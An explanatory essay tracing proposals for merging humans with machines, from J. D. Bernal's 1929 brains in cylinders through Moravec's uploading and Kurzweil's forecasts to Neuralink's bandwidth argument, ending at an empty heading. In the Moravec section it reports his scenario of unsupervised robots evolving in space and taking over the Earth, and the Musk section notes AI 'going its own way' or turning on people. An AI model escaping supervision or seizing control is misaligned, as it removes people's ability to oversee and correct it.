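# J. D. Bernal's mechanized humans and the proposal that people merge with AI

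## What did Bernal propose in 1929, and why?

Several prominent technologists argue that people should merge with artificial intelligence (AI), because otherwise they will be outpaced by superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Merging means joining human minds to AI systems so closely that the two act as one. This could happen through a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it, or through mind uploading, which means copying or transferring the workings of a brain into a computer. In the loosest sense, constant use of AI would count too. Some advocates add that merging would help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want them to. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil have made versions of this case since the 1980s,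 and the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Sam Altman made theirs later. John Desmond Bernal (1901–1971), an Irish-born physicist who used X-rays to study the structure of crystals and living matter, had already described much of this technology in a short book of 1929, including brains in machines and brains wired to other brains.

Bernal (1929) took the title *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* from the three traditional enemies of the soul, which he reinterpreted scientifically as the physical universe, the human body, and people's own desires and fears. He was in his twenties and working at Cambridge, and Rose and Rose (2017), in *Red Scientist*, say he wrote the book before and during his conversion to Marxism. It belonged to To-Day and To-Morrow, a series in which writers described the state of a subject and then guessed at its future. The series ran to 110 volumes, according to Ego Media's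 *The To-Day and To-Morrow Book Series, 1923–1931*. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had opened it with *Daedalus*, in which he predicted that babies would be grown outside the womb. Philip Ball reads Bernal's essay as a response to Haldane in *Early Visions of Transhumanism Were… Wild*, a book extract on Lit Hub.

### The brain in the cylinder

People change their surroundings much faster than evolution changes their bodies, so Bernal thought that anyone who wanted a different body would have to make one. Haldane favoured altering heredity, but Bernal found that slow and "finally limited by the possibilities of flesh and blood", and he preferred surgery. The historian Patrick McCray, in *Worldly Devils*, counts changes to the genetic code as part of Bernal's scheme, but Bernal mentions them mainly to explain why he preferred surgery. He saw surgery as an extension of tool use. The ape-ancestor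 that picked up a stone had already added something to its body, and clothes and spectacles came later. Nearly all of these additions stayed outside the skin, and Bernal thought the decisive step would be to put them inside.

Bernal imagined the first patient as an eminent physiologist who has broken his neck, or whose body has worn out, and who must give up either his body or his life. He reasoned that a brain supplied with fresh blood is alive. Experimenters had already tried this on a dog, which he considered three-quarters of the way to doing it with a person. But he thought a brain with no contact with the world might as well be dead, so surgeons would have to connect its nerves to apparatus that could send and receive messages. Because nerve impulses are electrical, he thought this would require only delicate surgery.

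If the early patients found the result tolerable, the operation might become the normal end of an ordinary life. A person would begin in one of Haldane's artificial wombs and then spend 60 to 120 years in an unaltered body, with time for dancing, poetry and love-making. Bernal called this the larval stage. The next stage would be something like a chrysalis. Surgeons would rework the existing organs and graft on new ones in "a complicated and rather unpleasant process", and the person would then learn to use them. The person would emerge as a mechanized man, Bernal's term for a living human brain kept in a machine that replaces the body.

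Bernal's machine was a short cylinder of rigid, fibrous material. Inside it, a liquid like cerebrospinal fluid would circulate around the brain at a steady temperature. The brain's arteries and veins would connect through the case to an artificial heart, lungs and digestive system, which would send back oxygenated blood. Much of that system might consist of living organs, as long as no single failure could cut off the blood supply. The eyes would look into an optical box and switch between periscopes, telescopes, microscopes and television, while the ears would receive sound from microphones and radio. Chemical tests would replace smell and taste. The limbs would be arranged like a crustacean's and range from micro-manipulators to heavy levers, and one set of organs would exist only to repair the others.

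Much of the mechanized man's equipment would be detachable. Spare nerve connections would let him attach a new sense organ, or a new machine to operate, whenever he needed one. He would have separate apparatus for slow movement, fast travel and flight, but Bernal expected little use for any of it because remote sensors and manipulators could take the place of travel. People would take turns using these distant organs, so nobody would own them in a strong sense. The brains might eventually hardly move, which Bernal thought safer.

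### The compound mind

The cylinder would only postpone death, because Bernal estimated that brain cells would live three hundred years, perhaps a thousand, even in the best possible conditions. Surviving beyond that limit would require more than one brain.

Bernal based his idea of a compound mind on the same connection that makes the cylinder work. He reasoned that if surgeons can join a nerve ending to an electrical device, they can also join it, through the device, to a cell in another person's brain. The signal is electrical, so it can travel by radio as well as by wire. Ego Media compares this radio sense with the wireless brain implant that Musk's company Neuralink announced in 2019. At first, people would use the link to pass thoughts to each other while working together. Bernal expected the links to become increasingly permanent, until two or more brains worked as a single organism,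 the compound mind. Its members would keep some individuality because the network of cells inside each brain would stay denser than the network between brains. Each brain would mostly attend to its own development and communicate with the others for some common purpose.

The group outlives its members because it replaces them one at a time. Before an old brain dies, its memories and feelings pass almost completely into a common stock. A newer brain then takes its place, and the group continues indefinitely, barring a cataclysm. Bernal did not explain how the memories would be transferred, though the members' survival depends on it. A college or an orchestra also outlives its members, but nobody thinks the dead members live on in it. A compound mind would preserve its members only if the shared memories amounted to the person, which Bernal more or less assumed.

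An anonymous reviewer raised this difficulty in *The Man of the Future*, which the Taranaki Daily News in New Zealand printed in December 1929. The reviewer suspected that Bernal knew he had failed to distinguish brain from personality and had no scientific instrument for dealing with the problem. Popowich (2021) makes a different objection in *Compound Brain or General Intellect*. Bernal treats individuals as complete before they join, brings them together from outside, and then promises that their individuality will survive. On Popowich's Marxist view, individuals form through social relations, so Bernal has the order backwards. Popowich seems to describe Bernal's starting point fairly, but the objection doesn't show that linked brains could not work as Bernal described.

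Two chapters later, Bernal warned that such close communication would impair the ego for the first time, and that each member would have to balance a private personality with a corporate one. He did not know whether the groups would fuse into one intelligence or multiply and come into conflict, but he leaned towards the second because of the distances of space.

Bernal thought the member minds would soon divide their labour, with some keeping the others working properly and some specializing in receiving sensations. They would form a hierarchy, which he thought deserved the name "complex mind". Because it would live so long, such a mind could stretch its sense of time until it perceived geological change as movement, or sharpen it until it could tell apart the fastest vibrations in nature.

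### Replacing the brain itself

In the last stage, the person loses even the brain cells they were born with. Bernal expected people to manufacture living material and then improve on it, using a thousand substances where nature had only one. This material would gradually take over what he called the inferior functions of the brain, such as memory and reflexes. Meanwhile the brain would spread out into separate groups of cells, or even single cells, with complicated connections between them. It could no longer move about, but Bernal did not count this as a loss because its senses would reach everywhere. Technicians could get to every part to repair or replace it, which would give the brain "a practical eternity of existence".

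All of this depends on the claim that replacing an organic brain cell with a synthetic one leaves consciousness unbroken. Bernal asserted this in half a sentence. In the 1980s, Moravec built a much more detailed story on a similar idea. Bernal went on to imagine a stage at which nothing of the original human substance survives, except perhaps as a relic, and then a humanity of scattered atoms that communicates by radiation and might finally turn into light. He stopped there because he could see no further.

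### His reasons

The wish to escape death motivates the first operation and, later, the compound mind. Rose and Rose see an echo of George Bernard Shaw's play *Back to Methuselah* in the hope of overcoming death through disembodied intelligence, and Bernal does mention Shaw's wish for lives of several hundred years. Bernal thought such lives would require artificial means, whereas Shaw trusted the human will to bring them about.

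He also thought the body wasted energy. In a civilized worker, he wrote, the limbs are "mere parasites" that take nine-tenths of the energy in food and also need exercise to prevent disease. (Nine-tenths looks far too high, since the brain alone uses about a fifth of a resting person's energy.) He found the senses inadequate too, and thought people needed organs to detect radio, infra-red, ultra-violet and X-rays, and electrical potential. People also had more machines to control than they could manage with two hands and two feet, and he believed the machines would be much simpler to run if the will controlled them directly.

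These complaints came from Bernal's view of what people are for. He believed that science would soon meet everyone's material needs, and that humanity might then "live to think instead of thinking to live". He expected machinery to serve discovery more than production. Much of that discovery would happen in space, in hollow globes about ten miles across, where a brain that needed little oxygen or food would do much better than a whole person.

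None of these reasons involves a rival thinking machine. The beings in the book that surpass ordinary people are altered people. A few passages come close to an exception. Bernal expected people to create artificial life, but as an aid to human activity, and he would not let it evolve freely except in experiments. Mechanisms would carry out the surgery under the control of transformed doctors, and others would regulate the air, climate and food supply of the space globes. His "war of the machines" is between people who want mechanization and people who hate it. He also says that the growing complexity of life calls for a better brain, which sounds a little like the modern argument, but that complexity comes from the world people have built, not from a competitor.

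The idea of an artificial brain was available to Bernal. H. Stafford Hatfield's *Automaton*, a 1928 volume in the same series, raised the possibility of a "mechanical brain", according to *The machine man of 1925*, a later study of how the series treated machines. The study still finds in Hatfield a general inability to foresee the electronic computer. Bernal's omission also follows from his method. He forecast by extending existing knowledge and deliberately left out "unimagined discovery", though he admitted that one such discovery might divert the whole course of development.

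Bernal could have revised this picture in a new foreword, dated November 1968, but he mentioned the electronic computer only once, alongside the laser, as a triumph of physics now used in guidance and communications. He then turned to the double helix of DNA, which he considered the greatest discovery in modern science. Arthur C. Clarke had already written, in the 1963 edition of *Profiles of the Future*, that many people find the thought of machines combining with us even more horrifying than the thought of machines replacing us (quoted in a mailing-list post by Fehlinger, 2001). Clarke credited the idea of combining, "probably", to Bernal, but in that passage he did not present it as a defence against being replaced.

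### His doubts

Bernal asked readers to take his account of the altered body "rather as a fable". Because the human mind has always evolved with a body, he worried that even a medically perfect operation would have large and unpredictable effects on the mind. He expected people to go ahead anyway, as people usually do. The effects might "wreck the whole organism" or greatly increase mental grasp. He declined to guess at the psychology of a completely mechanized being.

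Bernal expected readers to find the bodily changes repellent, and admitted that he felt the same distaste when he imagined them. McCray found that London's Daily Herald greeted the book in February 1929 with the headline "NO MORE SEX!", though Bernal had forecast that the sexual instincts would survive in some unrecognizable form, partly as research and mostly as art. The reviewer in the Taranaki Daily News asked whether the scientist, as a man, actually wants these things. The closest Bernal comes to a reply is that people change as they get what they want, and then want something new. That may well be true, and it would explain why mechanized people might be content, but it gives an unaltered person in 1929 no particular reason to become mechanized.

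Even so, Bernal gave the scheme, "or something like it", "about an even chance" of happening. The figure isn't based on a calculation. It covers the colonies in space as well as the cylinders, and "something like it" is so vague that it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

### The split in humanity

Bernal doubted that everyone would take part. He pointed out that evolution does not usually transform a whole species, and that more fish stayed in the sea than ever left it. He used the word "dimorphism" for a split of humanity into altered and unaltered kinds.

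Bernal thought scientists would bring this change about, largely without meaning to. As psychology improved, advice would matter more and force less, so real power would shift to bodies of expert advisers. The prosperous majority would gladly let these experts rule, and the experts could use psychology to keep the masses docile while letting them feel free. Once the surgery began, it would divide scientists and "those who thought like them", perhaps a tenth of the world's population, from everyone else. The rest would see them as useful fanatics and leave them alone, and would realize that something terrifying had happened only when it was too late to do anything about it.

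Bernal wrote that in 1929 the balance was against a split between scientists and the rest of humanity. Scientists could not easily become a closed caste, because laboratories need many routine workers and science has to recruit talent from every class. Scientists are also emotionally conservative, and he thought the suggestion that they were founding a new species would shock them more than anyone. But he expected these obstacles to weaken with time, while scientific institutions would gain their own money and, in some future Soviet state, gradually become the government.

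Bernal suggested two possible fates for the other nine-tenths of humanity. If the world did not have room for both kinds of people, the altered ones would have to reduce the numbers of the rest, "in self-defence", until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. Or the altered people might move into space and leave the Earth to the old humanity, as a "human zoo" managed so cleverly that its inhabitants never realize they are there for observation and experiment. He remarked that this ought to please both sides. It is hard to tell how far he was joking. Either way, ordinary people in Bernal's future would have reason to fear the superior minds of their former colleagues and neighbours.

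### Would machines outside the body do as well?

Bernal himself raised the most practical objection, that the surgery might be unnecessary because sufficiently responsive machines outside an unaltered body could provide all the extra control people want. He replied that even if the first mechanized men performed worse than healthy people, they would be better off than dead ones. He also argued that the inherited human body and mind must eventually become the limit on progress, and that mechanized man would then surpass normal man, whom he called "an evolutionary dead end".

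The statistician Cosma Shalizi called this balderdash in the notes, signed CRS, to his online edition of the book (last changed in December 1994). He argued that if ordinary people can operate the same machines, there is no bodily reason for the surgery. There is no mental reason either, since the man in the box has the same brain as before. He would probably think worse with it, because brain and body evolved together and go wrong together, as they do in fever or drunkenness. Shalizi expected madness or warped emotions, which is a lot to suffer for "the dubious privilege of turning your nose into a spectrometer".

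Shalizi's argument is a little hasty in places. Bernal never quite concedes that outside machines would be just as easy to control; earlier in the chapter he says that working them directly by the will would be far simpler. The point about having the same brain also doesn't apply to the compound mind or the synthetic cells, which both change the brain. But that point seriously weakens the case for the cylinder. If the cylinder alone gives no mental advantage, Bernal's promise that mechanized man will pull ahead depends on the later and much more speculative steps, and the people who go first must risk madness with no assurance that those steps will work.

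Shalizi also suggested that our tools evolve instead of our bodies, since Bernal had already counted tools as part of the effective human body. Human bodies would then need to change no more than the DNA code has in the last few billion years. This seems the better plan for a healthy person who wants X-ray vision or a third hand, but it wouldn't help the physiologist with the broken neck.

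## Why did Moravec and Kurzweil want people to become machines?

Several years before Shalizi, Moravec had noticed the same weakness in schemes like Bernal's cylinder, which is that they keep the old brain. Shalizi saw this as a reason to leave the body alone, while Moravec saw it as a reason to replace the brain too. Moravec thought people would need to do so because machines were going to outthink them. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he made that forecast and described the surgery for replacing the brain.

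### The forecast

Human culture has always depended on human bodies to carry it on. In *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that "our DNA will find itself out of a job" once robots could build, maintain and improve themselves, because culture would then pass from one generation of machines to the next without human bodies.

In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) explained how he estimated when a personal computer would match the human brain. He started with the retina, the part of the nervous system he thought scientists understood best. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each carries roughly ten results a second. A computer-vision program needs at least 100 instructions for each result, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume,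 so Moravec compromised on a factor of 10,000. That gave ten trillion instructions per second, about a million times the power of a desk computer of the day. Computing power per dollar had grown a thousandfold every twenty years since 1900. At that rate, personal computers would match the brain in forty years, around 2030.

The factor of 10,000 is not much better than a guess, but on Moravec's trend a tenfold mistake moves the date by only about seven years. The hardware came earlier than he predicted. Supercomputers reached ten trillion arithmetic operations per second around 2000, and graphics cards for home computers did so in the second half of the 2010s.

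Moravec's best robot of 1979 took five hours to travel 90 feet and completed the trip three times out of four, according to Platt's *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for Wired. Moravec nevertheless told Platt that by about 2040 robots would do every job better than people.

This prospect seems to have annoyed Moravec more than it frightened him. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, a paper written before the book, Moravec (1986) complained of the "annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines would overtake people in every area and shut them out of the interesting developments. He hoped to live long enough to explore the universe, but thought a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to machines describe their discoveries in baby-talk. He wanted a better brain because machines were going to have one, whereas Bernal had wanted one because the world was getting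 complicated.

### Getting the mind out of the brain

Moravec considered two easier options in *After Life* and rejected both. The first was to genetically engineer cleverer people, but they would still be made of protein, which tolerates only a narrow range of temperatures and pressures. Their neurons would still switch fewer than a thousand times a second, while computer components already switched billions of times. Moravec wrote that such a person would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". The second option was to transplant a brain into a robot body, which is more or less Bernal's cylinder. Moravec objected that this would leave the biggest handicap, the brain's limited and fixed intelligence.

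Moravec imagined an operation that takes the mind out of the brain. The patient is awake, with only the skull numbed, and a computer stands beside the table. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand containing microscopic machinery on the brain. The hand maps the chemistry of the top few millimetres and detects the pulses passing between the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a thorough knowledge of how brains work to write a program that imitates that layer. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match almost perfectly.

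The patient then gets a button that makes electrodes in the hand override the living layer and send the program's signals to the rest of the brain. If the patient notices no difference when pressing it, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the tissue, and moves down to the next layer. Once the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand, and the body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of darkness, the patient wakes in a new body of any style or colour.

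Moravec also proposed a milder method, which begins with the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Surgeons had found that cutting it relieved some forms of epilepsy and seemed to do little harm, though careful experiments found odd effects. Patients who read the word "brush" could pick out a brush with the right hand but not with the left. Moravec inferred that the two halves can work independently and communicate when a task requires it.

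He proposed cutting the bundle and connecting both ends to a computer. At first the computer would only relay and analyze the signals between the two halves of the brain. Once it had learned to imitate both halves, it would begin to add messages. As the brain failed with age, the computer would take over the lost functions, until the mind was running entirely on the computer. This is the closest of Moravec's methods to later proposals for brain implants, because the machine starts as an addition to the brain. But if people manage so well without the bundle, its signals may reveal less about how they think than he hoped.

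For people who did not want surgery, Moravec suggested a computer worn like eyeglasses. It would watch and listen throughout the wearer's life and learn to predict every response. When the wearer died, its program would be transferred to a mechanical body.

### Would people keep up, and did he mind if not?

Moravec promised that people who made the transfer could participate fully in the machines' world. They could turn up a speed control and think a thousand times faster. They would have to delay boredom, since the speed-up might otherwise be unbearable, and then enlarge their memories, since a month would feel like most of a century. They could store copies of themselves in case of accidents and travel between planets as laser signals.

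They could also exchange memories and skills. Since other people would usually have better ones, Moravec expected that "in the long run you will remember mostly other people's experiences". This resembles Bernal's compound mind, except that Bernal promised its members some lasting individuality, while Moravec expected the idea of a separate person to become fuzzy.

Near the end of the 1986 paper, Moravec argued that competition forces anything that survives long enough to keep changing in directions it does not choose. Whatever its starting point, it ends up shaped by the universe. He concluded that it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines go on alone or in partnership with copies of people. This is a problem for the argument that people must merge with machines to avoid being left behind. By Moravec's account, merging gives a person a place in the future only for a while, and only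 if the person keeps turning into something else. Merging may still be worthwhile for someone with only a few decades left.

Moravec also didn't mind if ordinary people lost out to machines. In the future he described to Platt, people first live in comfort on taxes paid by automated companies. Then one of those companies fails and leaves its research robots unsupervised in space, where they compete and evolve until they want the Earth. Moravec didn't think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". Platt called this our demise, but Moravec disagreed. He saw the robots as humanity's children and argued that a new generation doesn't make its parents extinct. He added that advanced machines might recreate past people in simulations.

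Platt also collected some hostile reactions. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in a long essay about Moravec's ideas. When asked about people who did not want any of this, Moravec replied that they would get used to it. He also said that nobody would have to buy a robot.

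### Is the pattern the person?

If the surgery kills the patient and creates a program with the same memories, it has not helped the patient keep up with machines. Moravec therefore needed a theory of what a person is. He contrasted his own view, pattern identity, with body identity, which holds that a person is a particular body and survives only as long as its material does. Under pattern identity, a person is "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body". He called the machinery that supports the process "mere jelly".

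Moravec defended this view with the example of a machine that scans a traveller, takes the body apart atom by atom, and sends instructions for building a duplicate elsewhere. Someone who believes in body identity must think the machine kills the traveller. Moravec thought the traveller arrives safely, as a message does when someone types it on one machine and prints it from another. If two receivers each build a duplicate, both are the traveller, just as two printed copies carry one message. In his view, the duplicates become different people only as their experiences diverge, so destroying one immediately would lose nothing, but destroying it after a year would be murder.

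Bernal's claim about synthetic brain cells was narrower. He imagined a brain that keeps working while its parts change, and he never considered a second copy. His claim could be true even if pattern identity is false, because a person's survival might depend on an unbroken process. Bernal came closer to Moravec when he wrote that the new life would keep "none of the substance and all of the spirit" of the old, but he was writing there about humanity's descendants, not one person's survival.

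Many transhumanists, who want to use technology to transform human bodies and minds, hold some version of Moravec's theory. Bernal's essay played a crucial role in the development of their movement, according to Coenen (2014) in *Transhumanism and its Genesis*. Kurzweil, one of these transhumanists, compared himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks, and wrote that even neurons replace all their molecules within a month. He exaggerated, since most of a neuron's DNA lasts as long as the neuron, but the body replaces so much of its material that a person can hardly be a fixed collection of atoms.

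The philosopher Susan Schneider criticized the theory, which she calls patternism, in *Artificial You* (2019). In an excerpt in Nautilus, she borrows a case from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to scan his brain into an android. The scan works, but Jake climbs out of the scanner still dying, and he and the android now have the same pattern. Schneider argues that they cannot both be Jake, any more than identical twins are one person, so having the right pattern is not enough. If we also require that a person follow a continuous path through space and time, Jake is the man who walks out of the laboratory, and the android is only his replacement.

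This seriously weakens Moravec's answer about duplicates. If each copy is the same person as the original traveller, the copies must be the same person as each other, but Moravec said that after a year they are two people.

The best reply is that a person can survive in a copy without being identical to it. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued for this distinction in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined that each half of a brain could carry a person's memories and character, and that surgeons moved the halves into two new bodies. If only one transplant worked, most of us would say the person had survived, and it is hard to see how a second success could turn survival into death. So perhaps what matters is whether a person's memories and character continue, and they can continue in two people at once. On this view, Jake has good reason to welcome the android before the scan. The view is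 less comforting afterwards, because nobody will carry on the life of the man who climbed out.

Moravec's surgeon leaves no original person behind, so the copying objection has less force against gradual replacement. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends survival in gradual cases by appealing to immanent causation, which roughly means that a thing's earlier states directly cause its later ones. During the operation, the remaining brain and the growing program cause changes in each other at every step, whereas a scan interrupts this process with a recording.

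Schneider is not reassured. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) describes a hypothetical product called Merge, which moves a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If a person is essentially a living brain, then at some point too little brain is left for the customer to still exist. Nobody would notice, because the successor would have the customer's memories and would sincerely report that all was well. No behavioural test could therefore settle whether the customer had survived.

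Turner and Schneider are more hopeful about testing for consciousness, because a patient with the wrong kind of chip might report that some experience had disappeared. Moravec's button also relies on the patient's report, but the surgeon has already tuned the program to send the same signals as the tissue, so the patient would probably say "no difference" even if some experience had been lost.

A defender of uploading can point out that Schneider herself has trouble saying which changes a person would survive. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *Artificial You*, even patternism with continuity added gives no principled way to separate uploading from the small, gradual changes that people presumably survive. There may be no moment of death to find, but that is a poor reason to go ahead with uploading when a mistake would be fatal and nobody could discover it.

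Turner and Schneider advise adding to healthy brain tissue rather than replacing it, and they want sellers to disclose the dispute about identity as they would a medical risk. The advice seems sound, but Moravec's complaint still applies, because a brain with an implant keeps its limits unless the implant does most of the thinking.

### Kurzweil's timetable

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that billions of nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells or smaller, would enter the brain through its capillaries and communicate with its neurons. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he focused on the neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain that handles language and abstract thought. He argued that a larger neocortex made human culture possible, but that the skull limits its size. He proposed using nanobots to connect its upper layers to simulated layers on cloud computers,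 where the skull would not limit their growth.

Kurzweil expects these connections in the 2030s. The biological part would stay about as capable as it is now while the artificial part kept growing, so the artificial part would soon do nearly all of a person's thinking. By 2045 people would be millions of times more intelligent. Kurzweil calls this the Singularity, a period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. His plan doesn't require removing any part of the brain, but Turner and Schneider warn that even additions might end a person's existence if they are radical enough.

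Kurzweil based the dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that progress speeds up because people use each generation of technology to build the next. He found that the price of computing had fallen exponentially through several changes of hardware, from electromechanical calculators to microchips. In 2005 he estimated that one human brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, so all of humanity, at ten billion brains, would perform 10^26. He projected that a thousand dollars would buy that much computing power by 2045. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would add a billion times that amount every year.

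Kurzweil's reason for merging is more cheerful than Moravec's. He mostly presents it as growth and a way to live much longer, and he expects merged AI to share human values. But he also suggests that people who don't merge will be left behind. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that by 2099 people without neural implants would be unable to take a meaningful part in conversations with people who had them.

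The AI half of Kurzweil's forecast has held up well. In 2005, many people thought his date of 2029 for human-level AI was absurdly early, but it now looks reasonable, or even a little late. His forecast for computing prices was too optimistic. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by about 2020, but Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card launched in 2025 at about $2,000, manages roughly a hundredth of that at standard precision. The gap is much smaller for the lower-precision arithmetic that AI systems often use.

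The brain half is far behind. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Kurzweil became product and vision adviser to Subsense, a four-year-old brain-computer interface company in Palo Alto, in September 2026. Subsense wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. Once the particles reached the brain, magnetic coils in a cap would use them to read or stimulate neurons. At the launch event, Kurzweil said that the goal was to merge the smartphone with the brain and that phones slow people's access to AI.

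Subsense has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice. The cap it showed was a non-working mock-up, and Oreskovic judged the technology to be years away, if it ever leaves the laboratory. The company plans medical uses first and a consumer product later. Even a complete success would fall well short of Kurzweil's nanobots, because the particles are not robots and depend on the cap to control them. A connection between the neocortex and the cloud by 2039 is still possible, but the trend in computing prices gives little reason to expect it. Cheaper chips do not solve the problem of getting a device safely into a brain, and they do little to shorten the years of trials that would follow.

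| | Bernal | Moravec | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is kept of the person | The living brain at first, later only its continuing consciousness | The pattern of the mind | The brain at first, and in the long run the pattern |
| What is replaced | The body, then the brain's cells | The brain and the body | Little at first, but cloud computers take over most thinking |
| Reason | To escape death and to sense, control and understand more | To avoid exclusion by superintelligent machines, and to live longer | To expand intelligence and live longer |
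| Who is changed | Perhaps a tenth of humanity, led by scientists | Anyone who chooses it | Nearly everyone, by choice |
| What happens to everyone else | The altered reduce their numbers or keep them in a "human zoo" | A comfortable retirement, then displacement by robots | They may refuse, but cannot keep up |

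## Could brain implants let people keep pace with AI?

Moravec thought the brain itself was too slow to keep up with machines. Musk worries more about the connection between the brain and the computer. He founded Neuralink in 2016 to make brain-computer interfaces, and his main argument for merging is about bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries per second. Engineers measure information in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

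### Musk's argument

In 2017 Musk explained his reasons to the blogger Tim Urban, who wrote them up in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. Musk divides the mind into layers. The first is the limbic system, which produces hunger, fear and desire, and the second is the cortex, which plans and reasons. Phones and computers already make up a third, so in his view people are already cyborgs. But the third layer is poorly connected to the other two. People take in information fairly quickly through their eyes, but they send it out by speaking or moving two thumbs, which Musk called "crazy slow communication".

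An implant would widen the connection until an AI system felt like part of the person. Someone who is hungry thinks "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry". In the same way, Urban explained, someone whose AI had just solved a problem would think "I got it". If the connection stays slow, Musk expects AI to go its own way, because people will be too slow to talk to. They would then be useless, or live like house cats, which he added would be a good outcome. (He also thinks a merged AI would be less likely to turn on people, which is a separate claim.)

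Musk quantified the argument in an August 2024 interview, transcribed in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He estimated that a person puts out less than one bit per second, averaged over a day, while AI could communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second. He said a conversation with a person would be "like talking to a tree" for the AI. He thought Neuralink might reach a megabit (a million bits) per second in five years.

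### Do the numbers work?

The one-bit figure is about right. In 2007, the psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues used recordings of students' daily lives to estimate that people speak about 16,000 words a day. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English carries only about one bit per letter, because a reader can guess much of what comes next. At five letters a word, a day's talk comes to 80,000 bits, or 0.93 bits per second averaged over the day's 86,400 seconds. Anyone who also types a lot would average a little over one.

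Musk reached the same conclusion with a weaker argument. He pointed out that nobody produces 86,400 tokens in a day, or one per second, but a token is roughly a word or part of a word and usually carries several bits.

The daily average also makes people look slower than they are, because it includes sleep and hours when they have nothing to say. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculated that someone narrating a presentation at 160 words a minute produces about 13 bits per second. That rate is a better starting point for judging what an implant could add. The table shows how long it would take to send a 100,000-word novel, or about 500,000 bits, at several rates.

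| Channel | Bits per second | Time to send the novel |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, averaged over a day | about 1 | 6 days |
| Speech, while talking | 13 | 11 hours |
| A rate Musk called vastly faster than any human | 10,000 | 50 seconds |
| Musk's five-year hope for Neuralink | 1,000,000 | half a second |
| Musk's figure for AI | 1,000,000,000,000 | half a microsecond |

AI would therefore still be a million times faster than a person using a megabit link. The person also couldn't think of words fast enough to fill the link, which could carry a novel in half a second.

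The terabit figure also overstates how fast AI thinks. Computers can copy files to each other at that speed, but an AI system needs longer to work out something new. A language model that writes 75 words a second produces fewer than 400 bits per second by Shannon's measure, about thirty times the rate of a person talking. Keeping pace with one copy of the model therefore seems much easier than the terabit figure suggests, but a company can run thousands of copies at once.

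Urban raised a version of this problem with Musk in 2017, noting that a computer would still think far faster than a person with an implant. Musk replied: "Does it solve all problems? No. But is it directionally correct? Yes." He asked why anyone would choose another direction. This is a fair answer to people who complain only that the link would be imperfect, but it doesn't address the possibility that something other than the link holds people back.

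### What Neuralink has built

In *The Merge*, Vance describes how Noland Arbaugh, who was paralyzed below the neck in an accident in 2016, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. On 28 January 2024, a surgeon in Phoenix removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull. A robot then sewed very fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes pick up signals from nearby neurons, and a device the size of a quarter sends the data wirelessly to a computer. Software works out which movement Arbaugh is trying to make and moves a cursor to match. Before the operation, he tapped a screen with a stick held in his mouth.

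The implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads. In the weeks after the surgery, many of the threads pulled out of Arbaugh's brain, and Musk told Fridman that only 10 to 15% of the electrodes were working. Neuralink changed its software to make better use of the remaining signals. It reported in 2024 that Arbaugh had reached 8 bits per second, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse. (The podcast transcript says "a bit per second", probably a mishearing of "eight bits".) The second recipient had about 400 working electrodes soon after surgery.

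These scores come from a test in which the user clicks one square after another in a grid. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct click counts as nearly ten bits, so 8 bits per second means a little less than one correct click per second. This is a huge improvement for Arbaugh, but it only brings him close to the speed other people reach with their hands.

By November 2026, more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies, according to a company announcement that Silverman quotes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Neuralink also said in the announcement that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. The implant is still experimental.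 The trials listed on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page are for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or severe vision loss, and none is for healthy people.

Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which hopes to read and influence neurons without pushing electrodes into brain tissue. OpenAI, the AI company he runs, joined its funding round of about $250 million in January 2026. Merge Labs wants to use ultrasound, which can reach deep into the brain, and engineered molecules that would make the activity of neurons easier to detect. Like Subsense's inhaled particles, this approach would avoid the problem of retracting threads. But ultrasound on its own mostly detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind the activity of neurons by a second or more, so a fast link would depend heavily on the molecules.

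### Is the limit in the link or in the brain?

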